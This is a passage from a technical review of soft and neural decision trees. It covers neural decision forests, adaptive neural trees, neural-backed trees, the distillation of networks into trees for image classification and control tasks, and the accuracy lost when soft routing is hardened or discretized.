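so the leaf-by-leaf loss is an upper bound on the forest's loss. They are equal only if every leaf that receives weight gives the true class the same probability. For the four-leaf example with true label "8", the forest's loss is 0.28 and the leaf-by-leaf loss is 0.49. About two thirds of the larger figure comes from one leaf, which receives 14% of the weight and gives "8" a probability of only 0.10. In the averaged prediction, the good leaf covers for it. With the leaf-by-leaf loss nothing can, so every leaf that receives substantial weight has to be right by itself.

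The two losses also have different optimal leaf distributions. With fixed routing, the leaf-by-leaf loss is lowest when each leaf holds the average target over the images, weighted by each image's probability of reaching that leaf. Kontschieder and colleagues' first leaf update gives this same distribution, because Q_ℓ(k) and M(x, k) are equal and cancel when the leaves start uniform. Later updates move the leaves away from it, towards values that work better when the leaves are combined.

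In *Mixtures of Experts*, a lecture for students, Hinton draws a similar contrast for models that predict numbers. Comparing the average prediction with the target encourages the experts to cooperate, with each compensating for the others' errors. Comparing each expert with the target separately encourages them to specialise. Later in the lecture, Hinton recommends an error function that takes the logarithm of a weighted sum of the probabilities that the experts give to the right answer. The forest's loss has this form, so it is not purely cooperative. Leaves can share the work on an image, but the leaf that already does best on it receives the most credit.

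When an input has a single true label, M(x, y) is highest if all the weight goes to the best leaf, so both losses favour routing each input to one leaf. Under the averaged loss, routing can stay spread over several leaves only when the target is itself spread over several classes, as a teacher's soft targets are.

The averaged loss and the leaf-by-leaf loss behave differently when a node firmly sends an image the wrong way. Suppose the root gives the right branch, which is correct, a probability of only 0.001, and the leaves on the left also give the true class only 0.001. About half of the averaged probability then comes from the right, and the gradient at the root is about −0.47 with the averaged loss, compared with about −0.007 with the leaf-by-leaf loss at β = 1. The averaged loss can therefore redirect an image that has gone to leaves where its class hardly appears. It helps much less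 when a node sends every image to the same side, because the leaves there then give every class some probability and both gradients are close to zero.

### What the forests achieved in 2015

Kontschieder and colleagues first tested forests without learned features, in which each f_n is a weighted sum of the raw inputs. They compared them with published results for alternating decision forests, an earlier method that trains hard trees with a loss for the whole forest. The soft forests had a lower average error on four of five data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on three. On the fifth, MNIST, a soft forest of 80 trees of depth 10 had an error of 2.8%, compared with 2.71% for the hard forest.

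Far smaller trees did much better on MNIST when a network supplied their features. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, had a test error of 0.9% with its usual softmax layer and 0.7% when ten trees of depth 5 replaced that layer. The trees reduced the number of errors by about 20 on the 10,000 test images, while the learned features reduced it by about 210 compared with the shallow forest.

The larger test used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the model's five most probable. Kontschieder and colleagues started from GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, which has softmax layers at three depths. They added some connections between its layers and obtained a top-5 error of 10.02%. They then replaced each softmax layer with a forest of ten trees of depth 15, and averaging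 the three forests' predictions gave a top-5 error of 7.84%.

*Deep Neural Decision Forests* credits the forests with the improvement because they were the only difference in architecture. But training also differed, with the baseline using batches of 50 images and the forest model using batches of 100,000 for 1,000 epochs on a cluster of 12 machines with GPUs. Averaging three forests probably helped too, since the average had a lower error than any one of them. The forests were also large, with hundreds of millions of split weights across the 30 trees, because each split node weighted 500 randomly chosen features. The experiment shows that a forest can replace a softmax layer in a large network without losing accuracy, but it is unclear how much of the 2.2-point gain came from the tree-shaped decisions.

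A later comparison was much less favourable. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, put a neural decision forest on ResNet18, a more modern network, and tested it on three small-image datasets. The forest's accuracy was 94.3% on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, against 95.0% for the network with its usual last layer. It was 67.2% against 75.9% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and 44.6% against 64.1% on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the forest as carefully as its inventors would have. Still, the loss of almost 20 points on TinyImageNet suggests that the forests need more care, or more computing power, when there are many classes.

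### Routing that hardens during training

Kontschieder and colleagues also recorded the output of every split node for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. After 100 epochs, many nodes were still sending images partly down both branches. The histograms after 500 and 1,000 epochs show the outputs gathering near 0 and 1, so each image reached only a few leaves with substantial probability. The leaves also became more specific. The average entropy of their class distributions, which measures how widely they spread probability, fell throughout training.

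No penalty pushed the nodes' outputs towards 0 or 1. The log-loss favours decisive routing when labels are single classes, and a deep network can produce it by reshaping its features until most images lie far from the nodes' boundaries. Kontschieder and colleagues describe the network's task as reducing the uncertainty of the routing.

A path can be uncertain even when each node on it is nearly certain. If each of 15 nodes sends an image the likelier way with probability 0.99, the whole path has a probability of 0.86. At 0.95 per node, the path's probability falls to 0.46. The histograms also pool all the nodes in the forest, including those that a given image hardly reaches. The trained forest still averaged over all leaves to make predictions. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht consider this a drawback, since a hard tree evaluates only the nodes on one path.

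### Why the accuracy holds

A neural decision forest can match its network's accuracy because it keeps the convolutional layers that turn pixels into useful features and replaces only the final classifier with trees. Frosst and Hinton's tree has no such layers, so it has to classify images using only weighted sums of pixels.

This also means that the forest does not remove the main obstacle to understanding the network. A reader who follows one ImageNet image down the most likely path of each tree passes 450 split nodes, each of which weighs 500 features with no specified meaning. Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace hierarchical features with hierarchical decisions, whereas a neural decision forest keeps the features and adds the decisions on top. Kontschieder and colleagues aimed for accuracy and did not claim that people could read the result. Fidelity can't be measured either, because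 the forest has no separate teacher to match.

### Adaptive neural trees

Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Neural Trees*, spread feature learning through the tree instead of placing it all before the root. In their trees, small networks called routers choose a branch at each inner node, transformers on the edges compute new features from those of the layer above, and solvers at the leaves are usually linear classifiers. These transformers are unrelated to the architecture behind language models. The sequence of layers an image passes through therefore depends on its route. A neural decision forest is the special case in which one large transformer comes before the root and the edges below it leave the features unchanged.

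The tree grows from the root. At each leaf, the procedure tries adding a router that splits the data and, separately, a transformer that deepens the features. It trains only the new parts and keeps whichever option lowers the validation loss most, or neither if neither lowers it. Once growth stops, it trains all the parameters together. As in the ImageNet forests, this last phase often pushed the routers' outputs towards 0 and 1. In one tree, it left a leaf with a 0.09% chance of receiving an image, so that branch could be removed.

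The best single trees trained from scratch had errors of 0.64% on MNIST and 8.31% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result was slightly better than those of plain convolutional networks of similar size. Starting from the weights of a trained convolutional network lowered the CIFAR-10 error to 6.72%, still well above the 3.74% of DenseNet, a much larger network. Following only the more likely branch at each router raised the classification trees' errors by at most 0.06 percentage points.

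Tanno and colleagues then removed the tree's parts one kind at a time, which gives the clearest evidence of what each contributes:

| Version of the tree (trained from scratch) | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.64% | 8.31% |
| No routers (a plain convolutional network) | 0.74% | 9.29% |
| No transformers (no feature learning along the path) | 3.18% | 39.29% |

Removing the splits raises the error on CIFAR-10 by one percentage point, while removing the features learned along the path raises it by 31. The version without learned features still used small convolutional networks as routers, but even learned splits could not make up for leaves that received only raw pixels. On images, most of the accuracy therefore comes from the learned features, which are the hardest part of the model to interpret.

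Growing a soft tree can fail when a leaf is turned into a split node whose two children copy the leaf's distribution. This method is natural because the split doesn't change the tree's predictions, so training can continue from there, but Temel (2026) proves in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* that the new node receives a gradient of exactly zero. The gradient depends on the difference between the right child's share of the probability given to the correct answer and the probability of going right, and these are equal when the children are identical. If the node also starts by dividing inputs evenly, both children receive the same updates and stay identical permanently.

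On handwritten digits, a tree that Temel grew in this way to depth 4 reached only 37% accuracy, because it never used more than its first two leaves. With a small random change to each new pair of children, it reached 92%, about the same as a tree that started at full depth. The size of the change hardly mattered. On 13 two-class problems, the fault did not reduce average accuracy, since two leaves were enough, but on seven problems with more classes it reduced it by 40 points.

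### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan and colleagues keep the whole network and reinterpret its last layer as a tree. That layer has one weight vector per class, and the network scores a class by multiplying its vector with the image's features. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the class vectors of a trained network as the leaves, one leaf per class.
2. Repeatedly join the most similar vectors or groups of vectors, until they form a tree.
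3. Give each inner node the average of the class vectors below it.
4. At each node, multiply the image's features with the vectors of the node's children and apply a softmax to get the branch probabilities.

The prediction is the class whose leaf has the highest path probability. Because classes and leaves correspond one to one, the averaged readout and the single-leaf readout always agree. This removes one difficulty of soft trees, although each path probability still depends on every decision along its path.

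The tree's shape comes from the network's weights rather than a search for good splits. When Wan and colleagues grew an ordinary hard tree on the features of ResNet18, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.5%, compared with 77.1% for their method. But the class vectors of an ordinary network do not suit the higher nodes, because the network was not trained to separate groups of classes. A tree built from such a network reached only 61.9%. Wan and colleagues therefore add the log-loss of the path probabilities to the network's training loss and increase its weight during training.

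With WideResNet, a larger network, the tree's accuracy was 97.55% on CIFAR-10, where the original network had 97.62%. On ImageNet, with a network called EfficientNet, it was 76.60% against 77.23%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet the trees did slightly better than the original networks, which Wan and colleagues present as a gain in both accuracy and interpretability. However, the additional training also improved the networks themselves when they used their ordinary last layer:

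| Data set and network | Original network | Network after tree training | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison. Using the tree to make decisions gains about 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and loses between 0.8 and 2.3 on TinyImageNet. The gains over the original networks seem to come mainly from the training term, which teaches the network to tell groups of classes apart. The losses on TinyImageNet are still small compared with those of the neural decision forest on the same data, and the result is a single tree with one class at each leaf.

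A path in this tree might run from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". It records which groups of classes the network's features favoured, but not what in the image led to those features. The node names come afterwards from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. If the leaves below a node are "dog" and "cat", the node takes the name of the closest category that includes both.

### Recent work

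Later work also trains soft trees and features together on other kinds of data. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) trains a linear transformation of the inputs together with a sequence of soft trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Hard trees would block the gradient needed to train the transformation. A neural network could replace the linear transformation, but the paper advises against this because each additional layer increases the risk of overfitting.

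Other work has moved away from soft routing to make trees easier to read. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) argues that soft forests often lose the exact symbolic structure of classical trees, and that their soft routing and dense weights can make them hard to interpret. *ConceptTree* (2026), a method for choosing a robot's next action from camera images, drops joint training. A ResNet-18 with fixed weights turns each image into 512 features, and a small trained layer converts these into values for a set of concepts. A hard tree with axis-aligned splits then chooses the action from the concept values. The network's features remain opaque, but each test in the tree compares a single concept with a threshold.

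## Accuracy tests: the soft tree against its teacher

Frosst and Hinton tested their method on three data sets. For each one, they trained one soft tree on the true labels alone and another on targets that included a teacher's predictions. They took each tree's prediction from its most probable leaf, so the reported accuracies include the small loss this causes.

### Digits, letters and a board game

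The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The Letter data set describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes instead of pixels, and the teacher for it was an ensemble of networks. Connect4 consists of Connect Four positions, and the model predicts whether the first player will win, lose or tie.

| Data set | Tree depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
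|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported | unknown |

The last column shows the gain from distillation divided by the accuracy gap between the label-trained tree and the teacher. On MNIST, distillation gained 2.31 of a possible 4.76 percentage points. It reduced the tree's errors on the 10,000 test images from 555 to 324, which is still about four times the network's 79.

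On the Letter dataset, distillation closed only 3 points of the 17.9-point accuracy gap between the tree and its teacher, and the distilled tree made 4.6 times as many errors as the teacher. Frosst and Hinton don't discuss why distillation helped so much less on this dataset.

Frosst and Hinton give no teacher accuracy for Connect4. As a rough reference, *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) reports 86.62% for a network on this game. If their teacher was about as good, distillation closed a quarter of the gap, although the two studies may have divided the data differently. The 2018 paper also reports 86.55% accuracy on MNIST for a distilled conventional decision tree of depth 10, compared with 84.50% for the best tree trained on labels, so conventional trees can also gain about two points from a teacher.

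Frosst and Hinton report one accuracy figure for each tree and don't report how much it varies across training runs. The gain on MNIST is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, because with 10,000 images the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.3 points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out as an explanation, especially for the 2-point gain on Connect4.

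"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" doesn't report fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and its teacher give the same answer, but the two models' accuracies put limits on it. The distilled tree and the network must agree on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the test images on MNIST, and between 76.9% and 85.1% of the test cases on Letter, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The Letter tree therefore gives a different answer from its teacher for at least one letter in seven, and in those cases it can't explain the teacher's answer.

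### What holds the tree back

Distillation changes the tree's training targets but not its design. The 2.31-point gain on MNIST therefore shows that the tree trained on labels had not made full use of its filters and leaves. Frosst and Hinton attribute this to the shortage of data at the lower nodes.

The rest of the gap on MNIST probably comes more from the filters. Each filter is a single weighted sum of pixels, so if a pen stroke moves a few pixels to the side, it falls on different weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image and builds larger shapes from their outputs. The results of Kontschieder and colleagues support this explanation. Their 80 trees on raw pixels did only slightly better than the single distilled tree, and far worse than a few small trees with learned features. However, the 80 trees learned from labels alone, and a distilled forest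 might have done better.

Fixed leaves also limit the tree, because a tree of depth 8 that uses a single leaf for each prediction has at most 256 different outputs. On Letter, a tree of depth 9 has 512 leaves for 26 classes, or about 20 per letter. The tree has to approximate any curved border between two letters with flat cuts. Finer approximations need more cuts and usually more depth, which leaves less data for each node.

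### A test with two features and no teacher

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* tests soft trees on synthetic data before applying them to bridge maintenance. Moayyedi and Yang drew 10,000 random points with two correlated input features and sorted them into four classes by the quartiles of a joint cumulative probability. The borders between these classes are curved and slanted, so the test shows how well a soft tree handles such borders when it has plenty of data and no pixels to interpret.

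They trained four models on 60% of the points, using 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Every model learned from the formula's labels rather than from a teacher, so the test compares the models' accuracy but does not measure how well a tree copies a network.

| Model | Size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tree, axis-aligned splits | at most 15 inner nodes | 57.10% |
| Hard tree, oblique splits | at most 15 inner nodes | 59.75% |
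| Soft tree | 63 inner nodes, 445 parameters | 90.35% |
| Neural network | 472 parameters | 97.80% |

Moayyedi and Yang describe the soft tree as nearly as capable as the network. That seems generous, because on the 2,000 test points the tree made 193 errors and the network 44. The ratio is a little over four, as on MNIST and Letter, though the match may be a coincidence. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that the network does better because it stacks two layers, whereas the soft tree computes all 63 node tests in one layer, directly from the input. A shortage of data is a less likely cause, because if the tree is balanced, each of its lowest inner nodes receives the equivalent of nearly 190 training points to fit three parameters.

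The soft tree's 30-point lead over the hard trees is weak evidence that soft routing improves accuracy, because the trees also differed in size and training method. The hard trees had at most 16 leaves, compared with 64 in the soft tree, and the algorithms that built them choose one split at a time.

Moayyedi and Yang also varied the temperature, the inverse of β, without changing the size of the tree. The soft tree's accuracy was 46.90% with the temperature fixed at 100, which makes the sigmoids almost flat. It was 90.35% at a temperature of 1 and 77.55% at 0.01, where the sigmoids are so steep that their gradients are unstable. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training gave the best result, 91.85%. A soft tree can therefore score poorly because training went badly, even if it could represent a much better solution. This makes it hard to know how close Frosst and Hinton's trees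 came to the best accuracy possible for their size.

### Trees that copy control agents

Many later tests of soft trees come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. These tasks usually have no true labels, so researchers judge a tree by its fidelity to the teacher's choices and by the reward it earns when it controls the agent in the teacher's place.

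Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) were among the first to distil such a policy into a soft tree. Their teacher was a deep network trained on the Mario AI benchmark, and they used the tree mainly to inspect which inputs led to which actions. Dahlin and colleagues cite this work as a case where the distilled model performed worse than its teacher. They point out that a tree's reward alone does not show how well it explains the network, particularly when that reward is lower than the network's.

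Dahlin and colleagues therefore measured reward, fidelity and size together, for soft and hard trees of depths 2 to 9. Their first task was mountain car, where the score drops by one point for every time step until the car reaches the hilltop. The teacher network had 1,419 parameters and averaged −154 over 100 episodes. Every soft tree averaged lower, although the confidence interval for the depth-5 tree, which had 190 parameters, overlapped with the network's. The hard trees of depth 7 or more, with 330 to 570 parameters, matched the network or did slightly better. Agreeing with the network's actions about 80% of the time was enough for a tree to earn a similar reward.

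The second task was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The teacher, with 38,531 parameters, scored the maximum of 200 in all 100 test episodes. Dahlin and colleagues recorded its actions over 750 episodes and trained the trees on 148,452 examples. Soft trees of depths 2 to 5 and 7 also reached the maximum within the confidence bounds, as did hard trees of every depth except 3. The smallest soft tree that averaged exactly 200 had 52 parameters, while the smallest such hard tree had 6, a feature and a threshold for each of its three splits.

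In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) copied a network that controls a simulated heat pump. The network receives the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and chooses one of five power levels. Its reward falls as discomfort and electricity cost rise.

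Van Puyvelde and colleagues wanted to avoid full trees, whose size doubles with every level. Their method trains the root first and divides the data between its two branches. It then finds the leaf whose outputs differ most from the teacher's, splits it, and trains the new node only on the data that reach it. This continues until the tree has a set number of nodes. Some branches can therefore grow deep while others stay short. Keeping the upper nodes fixed makes training steadier, but, as in CART, later training can't correct a poor early split.

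Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared these asymmetric trees with full trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, using two months of data for training and 14 days for testing. Given enough nodes, the asymmetric trees' average daily rewards were closer to the teacher's than those of full trees of the same size. The evidence is thin because they present the rewards only as boxplots, from a single simulated building over two weeks. They also write that they convert each soft node into a hard test on one feature after training, but they don't make clear whether the boxplots show the trees before or after this step. The result supports adding nodes where they are needed, but it may not measure how well a soft tree performs.

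Moayyedi and Yang's bridge application, like their synthetic test, had no teacher. They trained a network and a soft tree separately to maintain steel girders in a simulation. The state is the proportions of the girders in each of four conditions, from good to bad. Every year the policy chooses between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement, and the aim is to minimize the combined cost of the work and the risk of failure. To make the starting conditions realistic, they fitted a distribution to records of 222 bridges in Oregon. The fitted distribution gave more weight to badly deteriorated girders than the records did.

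Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the average cost per element was 1,541 units with the network and 1,577 with the soft tree, which had about twice as many parameters. This 2.4% difference could easily be due to chance, because costs varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 640 and 696. When Moayyedi and Yang made the training penalty on large weights ten times stronger to get a simpler tree, the average cost rose to 3,754.

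### Tasks that one split can nearly solve

Soft trees look much better on these control tasks than on MNIST and Letter, but the tasks may be too easy to reveal a difference. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a known solution to CartPole that uses a single oblique split. It pushes the cart right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive, and left otherwise. If one split is enough, a full score for a soft tree of depth 3 is weak evidence that soft trees can replace networks on harder problems.

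The mountain car is also an easy task. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) reports an average of −117.4 for a hard tree with one split that copied a different network, presumably by pushing the car in the direction it was already moving. This is well above the −154 of Dahlin and colleagues' teacher, so it is less surprising that some hard trees slightly outperformed that teacher. On the bridge task, too, Moayyedi and Yang later reduced the soft tree to a single split, and its cost was only 3.5% higher than the network's.

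### Why reward can match when fidelity does not

A tree can earn the same reward as its teacher without always choosing the same actions. Ding and colleagues trained soft trees on 10,000 episodes of a longer version of CartPole, with a maximum score of 500. Their teacher was a set of hand-written rules, not a neural network. Soft trees of depths 2 to 4 agreed with the teacher on about 94% of actions, and all of them scored 500. If that rate of agreement held while the trees were in control, they would have differed from the teacher on about 30 actions per episode.

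One reason is that several actions may be equally good. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a 20 by 20 grid in which an agent walks to the top right corner and should avoid some mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are both optimal. Suppose the teacher starts in the bottom left corner and first goes all the way up, while the student first goes all the way right. Both need 38 steps and avoid the mud, although they disagree in every cell where both actions are optimal. The paper's method, which learns rules instead of a tree, counts an action as correct if the teacher rates it nearly as high as the best one. Fidelity tests for soft trees could do the same.

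Mistakes also differ in how much they cost. A push in the wrong direction hardly matters when the pole is almost upright, because the next push can correct it, but the same mistake may end the episode when the pole is about to fall. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the reward that the student loses relative to the teacher is exactly

loss = E Σ_t [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

where E means the average over episodes. V(s) is the average future reward from state s under the teacher's policy. Q(s, a) is the average if the agent first takes action a and then follows the teacher's policy. The sum runs over the states that the student visits and the actions it takes there. If the student's action is as good as the teacher's, the term is zero, whether or not the two actions are the same. A disagreement in a critical state can make the term very large.

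Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, and researchers often measure it on states other than those the student visits. For CartPole, Dahlin and colleagues compared actions on a regular grid of cart positions, pole angles and velocities. But every episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart near the centre, and a good policy keeps them there, so many states on the grid rarely occur. The soft tree that agreed with the network most often on this grid had depth 9, which Dahlin and colleagues do not list among the depths that reached the maximum reward. They suggest that the choice of test states may explain why fidelity and reward were not clearly related.

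Conversely, high fidelity can go with poor performance. Ding and colleagues found this in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft. They tested both ordinary soft trees and cascading trees, in which one soft tree computes new features and a second uses them to choose the action.

| Tree | Agreement with the teacher | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, depth 4 | 85.4% | 58 |
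| Soft, depth 5 | 87.6% | 191 |
| Soft, depth 7 | 88.9% | 194 |
| Cascading, depths 2 and 2 | 88.2% | 107 |
| Cascading, depths 3 and 2 | 90.4% | 200 |

Going from depth 4 to depth 5 raised agreement by 2.2 points but more than tripled the reward. Two further levels raised agreement by 1.3 points and hardly changed the reward. The smaller cascading tree agreed with the teacher more often than the soft tree of depth 5, but its reward was much lower. These averages are uncertain, with reported spreads of 124 to 246 points, but they give little reason to use agreement as a substitute for reward.

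None of the soft trees reached 90% agreement with the teacher in LunarLander, even though Ding and colleagues could write the teacher's rules as a decision tree. Copying this teacher therefore did not require turning a network's hidden features into splits. The soft trees may have been too shallow, or training may have failed to find the right splits.

A small mistake can also lead to larger ones. Dahlin and colleagues trained their trees on states that the teacher had visited. When the student takes a different action, it may reach a state that the teacher would have avoided, where the training data contain few examples of what to do. A test on the teacher's recorded states cannot detect this, so the tree has to control the agent during testing.

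Some researchers have changed the training goal for this reason. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* puts avoiding serious mistakes in critical states ahead of matching the teacher. On CartPole, its best 7-node hard tree scored 194 on average, against 168 for a tree trained only to copy the teacher. But another version of the method averaged only 113 at this size, and with 63 nodes, copying did about as well as the best version. Coppens and colleagues' 2021 method first learns a simple set of rules, then runs them in the environment and refines them where their mistakes reduce performance.

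### What a matching score can establish

A high score shows that the tree performs well on inputs like those in the test. On MNIST, these are digits from the same collection, and in the control tasks, states from the same simulation. Two models that agree on such inputs may respond differently to others, such as digits shifted to one side or a heat pump in a badly insulated house. None of these tests changed the conditions like this between training and testing.

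Matching scores are even weaker evidence of how the teacher works. In the bridge study, the network and the soft tree performed similarly although neither learned from the other, so similar performance doesn't require similar reasoning. The same caution applies to distilled trees, and Frosst and Hinton write that theirs "works in a completely different way" from the network. To explain the teacher with such a tree, a researcher would need further evidence. They could, for example, change the features that the tree relies on and check whether the network's answers change too.

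Soft trees without learned features seem to do much worse on harder tasks, as those of Tanno and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. For control tasks, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *SkillTree* that differentiable trees are generally limited to simple environments with few input dimensions. They name long tasks, high-dimensional inputs and continuous actions as the main difficulties.

Wen and colleagues' own method handles robotic manipulation by giving the tree an easier problem. A network first learns a fixed set of skills, each of which produces a short sequence of movements. A soft tree then chooses the next skill at regular intervals, and the network carries it out. They report performance comparable to that of methods based entirely on networks. The tree can show why the robot switched skills, but not how the network produces the movements within each skill.

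## Conversion tests: what is lost when soft routing is made hard

Most of the scores in the previous section come from trees that send every input down every branch and weigh every feature at every node. Few people could follow such a tree, so researchers often convert it after training. Hardening makes each input follow a single path but leaves the node weights as they are. Discretization also reduces each node to a test on one feature and each leaf to one answer, so the result looks like the iris tree. Both conversions produce a hard tree, but hardening has usually reduced accuracy very little, while discretization has often reduced it severely.

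### Hardening: one path through the same nodes

An engineer can harden a tree by taking the most probable leaf or by following the likelier branch at each node, and these two rules can pick different leaves. Li and colleagues describe the branch-by-branch rule as prone to local optima and expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat. But it can agree with the averaged readout when the most probable leaf does not. Suppose the root sends an input right with probability 0.55, split equally between two leaves that both firmly favour class A. On the left, a single leaf with a path probability of 0.43 favours class B. The averaged readout predicts A because A's leaves hold 0.55 of the weight. Following the likelier branch at each node also gives A, but the most probable leaf gives B.

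The two rules can disagree only when no leaf has a path probability above one half. If a leaf does, no other leaf can be as probable, and every branch on the way to it must also have a probability above one half, so following the likelier branches leads to the same leaf. On a path of nine nodes, a probability of at least 0.93 at each node is enough to guarantee this. Training often pushes nodes towards such values without any penalty, as it did in the ImageNet forests.

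Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, measured the cost of both rules. Their ProtoTree puts a soft tree on top of a convolutional network. Each node holds a prototype, a small patch from a training image, and the network looks for the most similar patch in the new image. The closer the match, the higher the probability of going right. Nauta and colleagues trained five trees to recognise 200 bird species and five to recognise 196 types of car, then compared three ways of making the prediction:

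| Readout | Accuracy, birds | Agreement with averaged readout, birds | Accuracy, cars | Agreement with averaged readout, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all leaves | 82.20% | – | 86.58% | – |
| Most probable leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% | 86.58% | 100.0% |
| Likelier branch at each node | 82.07% | 98.7% | 86.43% | 99.2% |

Using only the most probable leaf barely lowered accuracy, and following the likelier branch at each node lowered it by about 0.15 percentage points. On the bird images, this second rule changed 1.3% of the answers but lowered accuracy by only a tenth of that. Most of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out, with corrections offsetting new errors. They probably occurred on images where the soft tree's predictions already had low confidence.

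These trees are unusually safe to harden. Before the test, Nauta and colleagues pruned every leaf whose class distribution was almost uniform, and nearly all the remaining leaves held a single class. The pruned trees had about 202 prototypes for 200 bird species and 195 for 196 types of car. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has inner nodes, so there was roughly one leaf per class. When each class has its own leaf, the averaged readout and the most probable leaf must give the same answer, as in the neural-backed trees of Wan and colleagues. Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree had 256 leaves for 10 digits, so several less probable leaves could much more easily outweigh the most probable one.

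Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was only marginally more accurate than using the most probable leaf. Hard routing raised the errors of Tanno and colleagues' classification trees by at most 0.06 points. These results come from image classifiers, and a tree whose routing probabilities stay close to one half could lose far more accuracy.

### Sampling paths instead of choosing one

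Hardening discards the branch probabilities once it has chosen a path. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that uses these probabilities when forecasting low blood sugar from glucose sensor readings. At each node, the chip picks a branch at random according to the node's probabilities, until it reaches a leaf. It does this N times and averages the results.

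Each leaf comes up with a frequency equal to its path probability, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the averaged readout. In a tree of depth d, sampling takes about Nd steps, while the work of exact averaging grows as 2^d. The typical error falls in proportion to 1/√N. To bring the probability of one class within ε of its exact value with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

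samples. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, this gives 185 samples, or 2,220 steps in a tree of depth 12, which has 4,095 inner nodes. For an error of 0.05 it gives 738 samples and almost 9,000 steps, so exact averaging would visit fewer nodes. Sampling therefore saves work only in deep trees or when a rough answer will do. The chip's energy use, 0.226 nanojoules per sample and 11.3 per prediction, suggests that it takes about 50 samples. To reduce the error, it calculates the top three levels exactly and samples only below them.

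The chip predicted 80% of the low-sugar events 30 minutes ahead, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Cheng and colleagues do not report results for the same tree with exact averaging, so it is unknown how much accuracy sampling loses. They found that noise in the glucose readings harmed the sampled tree much less than it harmed conventional hard trees and random forests. This suggests that soft routing protects against small errors near a threshold, and that hardening might remove this protection. A fairer test would harden the same tree and add the same noise.

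Sampling does little to make the tree more readable. Each sample follows one path, but repeated samples for the same input can follow different paths, so no single path explains the prediction.

### Discretization: one feature per node

A hardened tree may still have a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels at each node. Silva and colleagues wanted a tree that people could read like an ordinary one, and converted their trained soft trees in four steps:

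1. At each node, find the feature with the largest weight.
2. Set that weight to 1 and all the others to 0, and divide the node's threshold by the original weight.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test.
4. At each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

The second step discards the most information. The CartPole rule from the previous section pushes the cart right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above 0. Discretization keeps only the angle, which has the larger weight, so the rule becomes "push right if the angle is above 0". Suppose the pole leans right at an angle of 0.05 radians but is swinging back to the left with an angular velocity of −0.3. The full rule gives 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15 and pushes left, but the discretized rule pushes right because it leaves out the velocity.

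This state is common. In the standard CartPole simulation, a single push changes the angular velocity by about 0.3 radians per second, and the pole must lean by 0.1 radians for the angle term to contribute as much as that change. When a good policy is holding the pole nearly upright, the direction of the push therefore usually depends on the angular velocity, even though it has the smaller weight.

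Simple geometry gives a rough idea of the damage at one node. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, vary by similar amounts and follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on the node's boundary. The share of inputs that the discretized node sends the wrong way is then the angle between the old boundary and the new one, divided by 180 degrees:

share sent the wrong way = arccos(|w_j| / ‖w‖) / 180°

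where w_j is the weight that survives and ‖w‖ is the length of the whole weight vector. If one feature has all the weight, the share is zero. With two equal weights it is 25%, with four it is 33%, and with eight it is 38%. The errors also build up along a path. If each of three nodes sent a quarter of its inputs the wrong way, independently of the others, only 42% of inputs would follow their original path.

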